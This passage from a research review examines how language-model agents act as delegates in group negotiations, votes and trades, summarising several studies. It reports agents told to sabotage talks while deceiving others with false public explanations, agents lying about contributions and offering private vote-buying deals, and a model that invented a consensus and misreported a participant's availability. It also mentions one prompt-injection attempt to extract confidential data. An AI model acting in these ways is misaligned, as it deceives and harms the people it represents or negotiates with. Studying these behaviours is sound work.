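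The saboteur scored more if the talks failed. Its instructions suggested isolating one party by pushing for packages that this party would oppose and others might support. In one transcript, a saboteur free to choose its victim picked the workers' union, proposed a package with no preference for union labour, and described the disadvantages to the union as minor. In a game with an assigned victim, the developer was considering a package worth 54 points to it, just below its minimum, then adopted the saboteur's term on union labour in a new package worth 71. On average, the developer's proposals were worse for the assigned victim. The saboteur had no formal power over the final proposal, but it could shift the outcome against one party by showing the developer an alternative that gave it more points.

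When a saboteur's packages differed sharply from everyone else's, the other agents often kept to what the majority favoured, and in at least one game the victim identified the outlier.

Some of the fall in the table's success rates from 81 to 63 per cent could come from a stricter requirement in the sabotage games. In the ordinary games, a deal could succeed even if it didn't satisfy one of the four parties other than the developer and the ministry. In the sabotage games, it had to satisfy all five parties other than the saboteur. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran each setting about 20 times, so the difference between 63 and 58 per cent could easily be chance.

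Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with smaller models. They confirmed that agents told to be greedy or adversarial behave that way and harm the group's results. They also found two faults in the original scoring program. The program lowered the developer's minimum by 10 points whether or not the developer had earned the bonus, and when it could not read the final proposal, it used the developer's last readable one instead. Both faults can inflate the success rates. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues doubt that the games can rank models reliably, because a model's relative performance changes from game to game.

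Both studies examine what agents do when instructed to be greedy or destructive, so they do not measure how often an agent with ordinary instructions would isolate another party.

### Binding votes with a hidden saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts these games so that every agent can make proposals and every proposal goes to a binding vote. Five parties take turns proposing one of 1,024 packages, and the others vote on it simultaneously, without seeing one another's ballots. The first package to get four of the five votes, counting the proposer's, becomes the agreement. If none passes within 15 rounds, the parties get their defaults.

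One of the five parties secretly wants the talks to fail. A package needs only four votes to pass, so this party can block one only if an honest party also rejects it. It also can't keep a package off the ballot, since each of the others has up to three turns to propose. It can waste its own turns on packages that nobody wants, which leaves the honest parties with 12 of the 15 proposals.

Every game had at least seven packages that would leave all four honest parties no worse off than under their defaults. But in the main setting, agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in only 47 per cent of games, and those on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini agents reached agreement in about 95 per cent. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on the first two models because the others left little room for improvement, so their detailed results describe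 models that were especially vulnerable to sabotage.

After each game, the agents in some conditions studied the public record and gave one another trust scores, which they carried into the next game. By the fifth game in the main setting, they ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the scores, Grok's rate rose by between 9 and 23 percentage points, depending on the setting and the scoring method. Gemini's rate rose by at most 16 points, and did not rise significantly in the main setting. The same instructions with random scores produced no significant gain for either model.

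In many of the failed games, an honest party proposed a package that all the honest parties could accept, but one of them joined the saboteur in rejecting it. With trust scores, this happened in around 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games in the main setting and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The honest party that cast the deciding vote had usually identified the saboteur, but in its private reasoning it recognised only 0.8 per cent of the time that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Some agents instead assumed that the package would fail whatever they did.

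The honest parties that cast these votes had instructions to bargain hard and to accept a package only after seeing evidence that the others were unlikely to offer more. One of them refused a package worth 77 points because it still hoped for one worth 92. This isn't clearly a false ballot, because a no vote with more rounds to come rejects the package in favour of further talks, which a delegate can sincerely expect to bring something better. The saboteur's no votes are also sincere, since it prefers no agreement. It deceives the others through its public explanations, which must fit the role it pretends to play.

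Agents made better use of predicted votes when they were making proposals. Of the proposals that Sarker and colleagues analysed, at most 13 per cent aimed to pass without a distrusted party's vote when agents had no trust scores, compared with 41 to 52 per cent when they had scores and instructions. In one example, the proposer treated the saboteur's vote as lost and concentrated on the other three. Ali's proposers showed little sign of such planning, though it requires only predicting that one party will keep refusing.

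In Ali's games, the requester's compromise usually didn't reach a vote. The right to propose removed that obstacle in Sarker and colleagues' study, but acceptable packages reached a vote and still failed. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the right to propose helps, because they use different models and only Sarker and colleagues include private payoffs and a saboteur.

### One agent that plans for everyone

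An agent that serves a whole group can also distort the set of options by losing or inventing constraints. In Yang and colleagues' 216 meeting-planning tasks, the model can propose any time and announces the result itself. The simulated users can object in conversation but have no binding vote. An attempt succeeds if the final time suits everyone whose attendance is required.

The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases, and the worst, Llama-3-70B, in 22.9 per cent. In the failed cases, the model did not find a time, chose one that a participant had ruled out, or relied on availability that nobody had confirmed.

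In one transcript, Llama-3-70B both lost track of a constraint and invented an agreement. It suggested Wednesday at 10:30 to six people, and four accepted. Oliver replied that he could manage 11:00 or 13:00 that day. Rupert said he was free only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of critical system maintenance. The model announced a consensus on 10:30 and told Rupert that this time worked for him. It never checked whether the other four could manage 11:00, which suited both Oliver and Rupert. A dishonest organiser could have produced the same result, but nothing in the task gave the model a reason to favour 10:30.

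Keeping track of several people seems to be the main difficulty. In a follow-up test, Yang and colleagues kept the same participants and constraints but had a single organiser answer from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models tested. GLM-5.3 also did better when users disclosed everything at the start, succeeding in 85.2 per cent of cases rather than 75 per cent. Success fell as groups grew from two people towards 20. The absolute rates depend on which model plays the users. When a weaker model did so, success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points.

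If every required participant had needed to give binding confirmation, Rupert could have blocked the 10:30 meeting, just as the requester blocked a harmful offer in Ali's game. But 11:00 would still not have been on the list unless participants also had the right to have their own suggestions considered.

A shared agent may also reveal what one user has told it in confidence. In a group vote, such a leak could give another household the information it needs to benefit from a false ballot. Yang and colleagues tested whether models would protect restricted information, such as salary records, from users not entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 per cent in the first round of conversation to 91.1 per cent in the tenth. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) propose enforcing such limits with separate software that gives the model only the information meant for each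 user and checks its replies before sending them. They report that this preserved privacy against all the attacks they tested. They did not test it on meeting planning, so their results don't show whether similar checks would stop an agent from losing a participant's constraints or inventing a consensus.

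## Tests of whether agents can predict votes and exploit them

To gain from a false ballot, the Coles' delegate has to learn what the Bakers and the Dunns want, predict how their delegates will vote, and find a ballot that changes the result in the Coles' favour. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Ali's proposers, for example, could see every principal's payoffs and still usually misjudged the vote. Researchers have mostly tested the three steps separately.

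### Learning what the others want

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information agents reveal about the people they represent when they arrange meetings together. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots. They have to schedule five meetings, one after another, and three of the agents attend each meeting. Errands and other commitments already fill most of the slots, and only a calendar's owner can see how disruptive it would be to move them. The agents talk first, then each participant books a slot separately. The meeting succeeds only if all three choose the same slot.

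After each meeting, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the slots in the other calendars had changed, on a scale from −3 to 3. Only changes towards the truth counted, with three points equal to one slot disclosed. The table shows the average total for each calendar's owner over a game, minus five slots allowed for necessary communication. A total can exceed 16 because a slot counts again for each agent that learns about it.

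| Model | Slots disclosed when all moves cost the same | Slots disclosed when costs differ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.3 | 3.5 |

A household's choice of model could therefore change how much it discloses by a factor of about four. The agent that spoke first about a meeting also disclosed about a quarter more than the others.

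The agents were poor at using what they heard. When they reported a change of belief about a slot, the change was towards the truth 52.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as an outside judge of the same kind of messages, reached 58.9 per cent. It also found about two and a half times as much disclosure as the agents reported, so Zou, Yao and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. However, their measure ignores changes in the wrong direction instead of subtracting them, so even random changes of belief would count as some disclosure.

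Knowing when people are free is also less useful for manipulating a vote than knowing which times they prefer. How inconvenient it is to move an errand is closer to a preference, and models differed in how often they mentioned it. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own inconvenience or constraints 6.3 per cent of the time, against 29.2 per cent for the other models. Saying less protected its principal's privacy but gave the others less information for sharing the burden fairly.

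Delegates can also pass on what they have heard. In an earlier set of 504 games, in which one model played all the agents, a keyword search found about 7,000 cases in which one agent apparently told another about a third agent's availability, and 1,757 similar cases involving costs or errands. Some of these games included an agent set up to pry, and keyword searches make mistakes, but the counts suggest that a household can't keep a secret just by withholding it from one rival.

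But forbidding disclosure would make meetings harder to schedule. Zou, Yao and colleagues ran simple rule-based programs on the same tasks for comparison. A program that sent its full list of costs to the organiser scheduled every meeting, while one designed to reveal as little as possible scheduled fewer than half.

CalBench assumes that agents describe their calendars truthfully. Its results therefore show how much cooperative agents reveal, but not what a delegate could learn from rivals that invent scheduling conflicts or exaggerate their own inconvenience.

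### Predicting how people will vote

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in October 2024, predicts the votes of a whole group. It uses language models to help people with different political opinions find a statement they can all endorse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes its method. Each participant writes an opinion, and one model drafts a set of candidate group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system then ranks the drafts for each participant by predicted agreement and uses the rankings to hold a simulated election.

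According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), participants then rank the top four drafts. The predictions therefore decide which drafts reach the vote, and if the model underestimates support for a draft, it may never appear. A delegate with the same two components could draft many proposals, predict the support for each, and put forward the one its principal likes best among those likely to pass.

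*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) had already used the machine's prediction method, which estimates how much a person will agree with a statement based on that person's own opinion. Its system combined the predicted scores directly instead of holding a simulated election. Depending on a setting, it could favour the statement with the highest average agreement or the one that left the least satisfied person most satisfied.

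No figure seems to be available for how often the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings match the ones people submit, which a manipulator would want to know. The machine can mediate without predicting individuals precisely, because people rank the final candidate statements themselves. Its usefulness in finding agreement is therefore not evidence that it predicts individual ballots well.

Studies that assess a whole electorate have the same problem. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers using language models to vote on behalf of people who abstain, and concludes that fair collective choice is resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. A group result can stay the same despite many errors about individuals if those errors offset one another, but in a group of three households, one error may make a false ballot backfire.

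One small study measured how accurately individuals' moral judgments, rather than their votes, could be predicted. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people spent an average of 18 minutes each in a structured dialogue with a language model and then judged 50 cases involving moral dilemmas. The resulting models of their values predicted these judgments with 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for a baseline system. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. The participants were cooperating, which a rival household would have little reason to do.

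A rate of 65 per cent would be too low to predict complete rankings reliably. If a delegate had that chance of being right about each pair of options, and its errors were independent, it would get all three comparisons among three options right 27 per cent of the time for one household and about 8 per cent of the time for two. But a delegate may not need complete rankings, since under Borda's rule it can sometimes use an estimate of the leading option's margin to find a ballot that gets it a better result.

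These systems also predict what people sincerely prefer, which is a poor guide to their delegates' ballots if the delegates vote tactically.

### Finding a false ballot that pays

The last step is the easiest to score, because a computer can check every possible answer. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed their June 2026 benchmark around this. Each test gives a language model one voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and the model must return a ballot. There are at most 120 possible rankings or 32 possible sets of ticks, so a program can score any answer exactly.

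The 600 elections use five rules: plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and a form of Copeland's rule. For each combination of rule and number of options, there are 20 elections in which a false ballot can help the voter who casts it and 20 in which none can. The second group tests whether a model casts false ballots even when they cannot help.

The design would test four models with four sets of instructions, producing 9,600 responses. One set tells the model to vote sincerely, and another tells it to get the best possible winner. A third reminds it that honest voting matters, and the fourth asks it to act as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the responses would show whether a model fails to manipulate because it can't find the right ballot or because it follows a norm of honesty.

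Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no results from language models, and they found no peer-reviewed measurements of how well such models perform this task. None seem to have appeared since. They do report how three simple strategies would score.

| Strategy | Gains when a gain is possible | Gets the best possible result in those cases | Casts a false ballot when none can pay | Average improvement in the winner's place on the voter's ranking when a gain is possible |
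|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always vote sincerely | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Cast a random ballot | 22.01% | 20.76% | 92.76% | 0.05 |
| Try every ballot | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.26 |

Random ballots succeed in 22 per cent of the manipulable elections, so a language model that succeeded only that often would have shown no skill. Random ballots improve the winner by only 0.05 places on average, because their gains are largely offset by elections in which they make the winner worse.

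Some of the scoring rules could make models look more manipulative than they are. Under approval voting with four options, the benchmark treats ticking the top two as the only sincere ballot. If the Coles ticked only the mountains and the mountains won, it would record a successful manipulation, although their ballot would be sincere by the usual definition. Under plurality, voters submit complete rankings but only first place counts. The benchmark still scores a ballot as false if a model swaps the last two options, even though the swap can't affect the result.

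The benchmark could also underestimate what a working delegate can do. It limits each answer to 256 tokens, or about 200 words, which leaves little room for calculation. A delegate that can write and run a short program would not have this difficulty.

Related evidence on language models comes from matching, in which participants rank possible partners and a procedure pairs them off. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that had complete information about everyone's preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to participants who rank a partner first, agents got more desirable partners by submitting false rankings. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, false rankings often left them worse off, even when some false ranking should have helped them. The results don't show whether the agents misunderstood the procedure or reasoned too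 elaborately about it. In matching, each participant gets a separate result, so the success rates don't apply to votes that bind a whole group.

### Neural networks trained to manipulate

Knowing every other ballot is unrealistic, and Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied what a manipulator can do with less. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network received its voter's valuations of the options and one of six kinds of information, much like the results of a poll:

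- the number of voters who rank each option first
- the order of the options by first places, without the numbers
- which option in each pair has majority support
- the size of each of those majorities
- the order of those majorities by size, without the numbers
- the option or options that would win if everyone voted sincerely

Holliday and colleagues trained the networks on many simulated elections, using examples of which ballots would have been best. They then tested the networks on new elections and measured each gain or loss as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst options. They compared the results with those of an ideal manipulator that had access to every ballot.

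The study tested eight voting rules, with preferences generated in three ways. For two of the three, large enough networks learned to manipulate every rule for an average gain, knowing only which option in each pair had majority support. Plurality and especially Borda were highly vulnerable. Networks gained much less under instant-runoff voting, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some of the other rules. Networks also needed fewer adjustable parameters to gain under Borda than under Stable Voting, which suggests that manipulating Borda is easier to learn as well as more rewarding.

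Overall, the rules most resistant to manipulation were Minimax, also called the maximin rule, and Split Cycle, which disregards the narrowest majorities in each cycle. Both elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. When the researchers placed voters and options on a two-dimensional map, with voters preferring closer options, even the best networks couldn't gain from manipulating either rule.

Holliday and colleagues did not test why Borda was easier than instant-runoff voting. One likely reason is that the networks' information suited Borda better, since the sizes of the head-to-head majorities determine every option's Borda score. In the holiday example, the coast beats the mountains and the city by one vote each and the lake by three, for a total of five. With three voters and four options, an option's Borda score is half the sum of nine and this total, so the coast scores seven. Consistent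 with this explanation, networks that were given the sizes of the majorities did noticeably better under Borda than those given only the winner of each pair. For most other rules, the extra detail made little difference.

Head-to-head majorities don't show the order in which instant-runoff voting removes options. First-place counts show which option is removed first, but not where its ballots go next. A manipulator who knows every ballot can work out the whole sequence, which may explain why the ideal manipulator did so much better than the networks. If so, instant-runoff voting resisted the networks because they lacked information, and a delegate that had learned the other households' full rankings could exploit it much as the ideal manipulator did.

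More options also made manipulation harder to learn. As the number of options rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's gains grew, but the networks achieved a smaller share of them. Computational hardness was again a poor predictor of whether networks could learn to manipulate a rule. They learned to gain under Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores, even though manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow.

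These networks differ too much from language-model delegates to stand in for them. Holliday and colleagues trained each network for a single rule and a fixed number of voters and options, and showed it the right answers. A household's delegate would normally have no such training. It would have to get its information from conversation, and it might refuse to misstate its principal's preferences. The networks also received accurate information, and the other voters in their elections always voted sincerely. The study shows that partial information can be enough for profitable manipulation in a small committee, but not that delegates can obtain that information or would use it.

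### Private deals before an election

A delegate could also try to make a vote more predictable by buying it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (August 2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues created a game in which language models could do this. Five agents each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each point it contributes, although the group gains. Every five rounds, the agents elect by plurality a manager who sees what each agent contributed and can punish or reward the others. Before the vote, candidates can privately offer rewards in return for support.

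The researchers compared games in which the manager was unpaid with games in which the manager earned five points a round. The table shows how many private deals each model offered per 100 turns. A turn is one agent playing one round.

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
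| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models offered deals only when the post came with a salary, and GPT-4o never offered any. A test with one set of incentives could therefore miss this behaviour.

The parties kept only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the promise to the reward. The manager broke 33 per cent and the voter broke 39 per cent, so an agent that treated a promised vote as certain would often have been wrong.

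The study also measured deception about contributions, counting a public statement as deceptive if the agent's actual contribution differed from it by more than five points or 25 per cent. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, the rate was 0 per cent for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok and 21.4 per cent for Qwen. When punishment was anonymous, the rate rose to 2.0 per cent for Claude, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok, and barely changed for Qwen, at 21.7 per cent. These statements concerned contributions to the pool, so the rates don't show how often agents would lie about their preferences or cast false ballots.

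The election results are only weak evidence about tactical voting. Groups whose agents all used the same model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48. Votes against the manager were usually split among several challengers. Agents that predicted this could have united behind one challenger, as voters often do under plurality voting, but the study didn't establish which candidates the agents preferred or whether they tried to predict the result.

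Seyedin and colleagues ran each version of the game only a few times and did not estimate the variation between runs. They did not check their classification of private messages against human judgment. They used older models, and each agent pursued its own score instead of representing a principal.

### Whether any study joins the three steps

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a scheduling task with some of the features needed to test whether agents can predict votes and exploit them. Five agents have private calendars and must agree on a 20-minute meeting. In one version, they search for possible times, propose candidates and then vote. With this procedure and a structured record of the talks, agents running on Qwen-Plus found a time that suited everyone in 63.5 per cent of cases, compared with 13.5 per cent in free conversation. But all the agents share the goal of finding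 a workable time, so none of them has a reason to predict the others' votes and cast a false ballot.

None of these studies has a delegate learn other principals' preferences, predict how their delegates will vote, and then cast a false ballot that benefits its own principal in a binding group vote. Multiplying the success rates for each step would not show how often a delegate would manage all three, because the steps affect one another. For example, delegates that know a rival is trying to predict their votes can mislead it during the talks. The rival may then make its own principal worse off, even if it correctly calculates the best ballot for the votes it predicts.

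## Experiments with people whose delegates bargain for them

In most of the tests described so far, no real person gained or lost from what a delegate did. A few researchers, however, have let language models bargain for people with money or belongings at stake. These experiments all involve trades, which bind only the people who accept them, while a vote can also bind people who voted against the result.

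### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

Zhu and colleagues recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three. They excluded any group with a member who didn't finish, leaving 243 people in the results. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody could see the others' values. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, such as seven red for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the game randomly picked one to make the trade. After nine turns, each player kept any gain over the starting value of their chips. Participants earned $10 for about an hour, plus a bonus equal to their average gain over three games, which came to about $4.50.

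Every group played one game with each kind of help, in an order that varied between groups. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate chose the move and made it, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. On any turn, players could ignore the help and act alone. All three kinds of help used the same underlying agent, so they differed mainly in how much control the player kept.

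The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest total possible with its chips. They compared the results with those of 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier experiment.

| Help available | Share of the possible gain | Difference from no AI | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | – | – | – |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 0.6 points | 0.89 | 1.00 |
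| Coach | 56.3% | 2.6 points | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 8.4 points | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect, and the correction allows for the greater likelihood of a chance result when three comparisons are made. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the delegate's advantage is suggestive but not established. The comparison with no AI is weaker than the comparison between kinds of help, because the groups without AI played at an earlier time. In simulations where the agent played all three seats, it captured 59.5 per cent of the possible gain, slightly less than the 62.1 per cent captured by people with access to the delegate. Either people and delegates complement each other or some of the people's gain was luck, which the margins of error allow.

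Groups did best with the delegate, but more than twice as many participants preferred the adviser, and 52 wanted no help. Many who chose the adviser liked keeping control. The instructions gave no information about how well the agent played, so some participants may have been reluctant to use the delegate because they reasonably doubted its ability.

### How a delegate changes the trades on offer

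In the earlier experiment, people tended to offer cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one, while the delegate offered larger and less even trades. Suppose the Coles hold red chips, worth 20 cents each to them, and value green chips at 60 cents each. The Bakers hold green chips, worth 30 cents each to them, and value red chips at 50 cents each. If the two households swap three red for three green, the Coles gain $1.20 and the Bakers 60 cents. If the Coles' delegate offers seven red for five green and the Bakers accept, the Coles gain $1.60 and the Bakers $2.00. Both households gain more from the uneven swap, even though the even one looks fairer.

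The trade also affects the Dunns, who had no say in it. If they value green chips at 80 cents, they could previously have bought one from the Bakers for anything worth more than 30 cents to the Bakers. The Coles now hold five of those chips and want at least 60 cents' worth for each. But the trade helps the Dunns if they want red chips and have only blue ones to offer, which the Bakers value and the Coles do not. The Bakers had no red chips before the trade, and now the Dunns can buy some from them.

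The next table shows how the trades differed in the experiment. Each game had nine offers, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Help available | Offers that led to a trade | Joint gain per trade | Joint gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.4% | 2.94 | 11.7 |
| Coach | 51.0% | 2.82 | 13.0 |
| Delegate | 48.3% | 3.20 | 13.9 |

Players made slightly fewer trades with the delegate than with the coach, so the delegate's advantage came from better trades. The adviser's trades were also better than the coach's on average, but other players rejected more of the offers its users made. The games with the delegate were the only ones in which players who accepted AI-assisted offers clearly gained more than those who accepted unassisted ones. The person the delegate bargained for gained slightly less per trade, apparently because the delegate conceded something to get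 the offer accepted.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the adviser's weaker results partly to its users' interference. Players sent 70.6 per cent of its recommended offers unchanged. When they changed an offer, they reduced its size 49 per cent of the time and increased it 37 per cent. The coach had even less effect, since fewer than a third of players changed an offer after hearing its comments. The researchers add that small, even swaps may build trust, which has no value in a game that ends after nine turns but could matter a great deal to three households that go on holiday together every year. Slow responses may also have weakened the results of the adviser and the coach. The agent took an average of more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which may have led some players to act on their own.

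### Whether people without a delegate benefited

Some players had access to the delegate but never let it make an offer. On average, they captured 21.8 per cent of their group's possible gain, compared with 17.9 per cent for players in the earlier experiment without AI and 20.1 per cent for those who used the delegate. Zhu and colleagues calculate that nearly half of the benefit from delegates went to people who had not used one. They describe the delegate as a market maker whose better offers improve the trades open to everyone.

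The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference between non-users and players without AI has a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Non-users also chose not to delegate, and people who trade well may be more likely to trade for themselves. Participants who wanted no AI help reported that the game took less mental effort, and across the experiment lower effort was associated with higher gains. Games with the adviser produced a comparable number of accepted, valuable trades that began with an AI suggestion. If good offers alone were enough to help non-users, non-users should have gained in those games too, but they captured only 16.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the result, and they recommend an experiment in which randomly chosen players must delegate.

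Another finding supports the idea of a wider benefit. Trades from offers that players made themselves produced a joint gain of 3.11 in games with the delegate, compared with 2.68 with the adviser and 2.75 with the coach. People may have copied the bolder offers they received, or the better traders may have been the ones making their own offers.

This experiment is still the closest anyone has come to showing, with real people, that a delegate can reshape the options to other people's benefit. In a group decision, such a delegate might propose a mutual gain nobody else had thought of, such as a cheaper week at the coast that also suits the Dunns. But the rules of the trading game removed most of the danger. Players who disliked an offer could decline it and keep their chips. Under majority rule, an equally bold proposal can pass over the objections of the person it harms, as many did in Ali's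 simulated committees. The players also could not talk freely, so a delegate had no chance to invent a clash or exaggerate what its principal would do without a deal.

The players also did not know when they were dealing with software. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits to others might disappear if people knew and became suspicious. In a group where everyone has openly sent a delegate, people would know from the start.

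### When some people have better delegates

Everyone in the trading game had access to the same agent, but households could have delegates of very different quality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of that difference in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, without checking with the employees they represented before agreeing to anything.

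The company ran four such markets at once with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real, and participants learned which market it was after answering a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

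| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are substantial for a market in which the median item cost $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Because the price estimates cover only completed deals, they may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding promising buyers and sellers rather than at haggling, though the people it represented did better either way. Anthropic considers the results similar to what Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025), a different team from the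 one that ran the chip game, found about model size and negotiating ability.

Participants seemed largely unaware of the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's results for statistical significance, so the survey could have missed a moderate tendency to notice. However, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas a household with a single delegate would never see what a better one could have achieved.

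In a group vote, a bad delegate could be even harder to detect and could do its principal more harm. A seller with a weak agent may get $38 instead of $65, but the agent can refuse any price below the seller's minimum. Under majority rule, a household whose delegate fails to find allies may have to help pay for a holiday it likes less than staying at home. The household also cannot easily tell whether its delegate bargained badly or the others outnumbered it. Requiring unanimity would let each delegate veto such a holiday, but the group might then reach no agreement.

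Stronger agents may also use tactics that stop weaker ones from properly representing the people they bargain for. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports on a project in which Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and home rentals. In one, an agent tried to get confidential information by sending the other agent text designed to change its behavior, a tactic called prompt injection. This single case shows that the tactic is possible, but not how often agents use it or how often it works. In a group vote, a successful attack could help a delegate predict how the others will vote.

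Vaccaro thinks advanced agents could give more people access to skilled negotiation, which many could not previously afford. But she warns that existing inequalities will grow if mostly wealthy people can use the best models.

### Instructions to bargain hard or to cooperate

People who can't afford a better model may not be able to make up for it with tougher instructions. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to be friendly to colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard and open with low bids. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. When Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions did not significantly improve the chance of a sale, and buyers who gave them paid, if anything, slightly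 more.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from randomly assigning models, because people chose their own instructions. People who ask for an aggressive agent may own different things or value them differently. Anthropic also mentions a somewhat different result from Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents does affect performance.

Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), deliberately varied the agents' instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents pitched and exchanged the books on an open trading floor. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

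The instructions still had some effect. According to The Insider, agents told to be as tough as possible got slightly better results, while more cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book. Some principals might be glad of this, while others might feel that the agent had given away something that belonged to them.

In a group decision, a willingness to concede can help everyone if it prevents the default outcome. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told one simulated developer to be greedy, most negotiations failed, leaving the developer without a deal too. In a swap market, a tough agent that scares off one partner can look for another, but under a unanimity rule the same few people must all agree every time. The small advantage of toughness in Project Swap may therefore shrink or reverse when every delegate has a veto. Under majority rule, the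 others might settle without a tough delegate, and the theory of strategic delegation predicts the same for a reluctant one.

The Insider, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how firmly agents should bargain, when they should check with their users, and how far they should trust other agents. One idea under consideration is to give each agent a document, signed by its user, that sets out what the agent may and may not agree to. In a group, such documents would let the other households check that an agent had authority to make commitments for its user. But if a document also revealed the user's limits, a rival could work out the lowest offer the agent was allowed to accept.

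### What delegates fail to learn about their principals

In Project Swap, missing information about the participants did more damage than poor trading. Each agent talked with its principal for about five minutes about what they liked to read. The principal also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's guess. The agent put pairs of books in the right order 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

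Accuracy of 61 per cent would be a poor basis for a vote. Suppose three delegates, each representing a household, vote by majority between the coast and the mountains, and each has an independent 61 per cent chance of correctly identifying which its household prefers. If all three households prefer the coast, it wins only 66 per cent of the time. If two prefer the coast and one prefers the mountains, the coast wins 56 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Real delegates could do much better by asking their households about the actual destinations instead of inferring an answer from a general chat.

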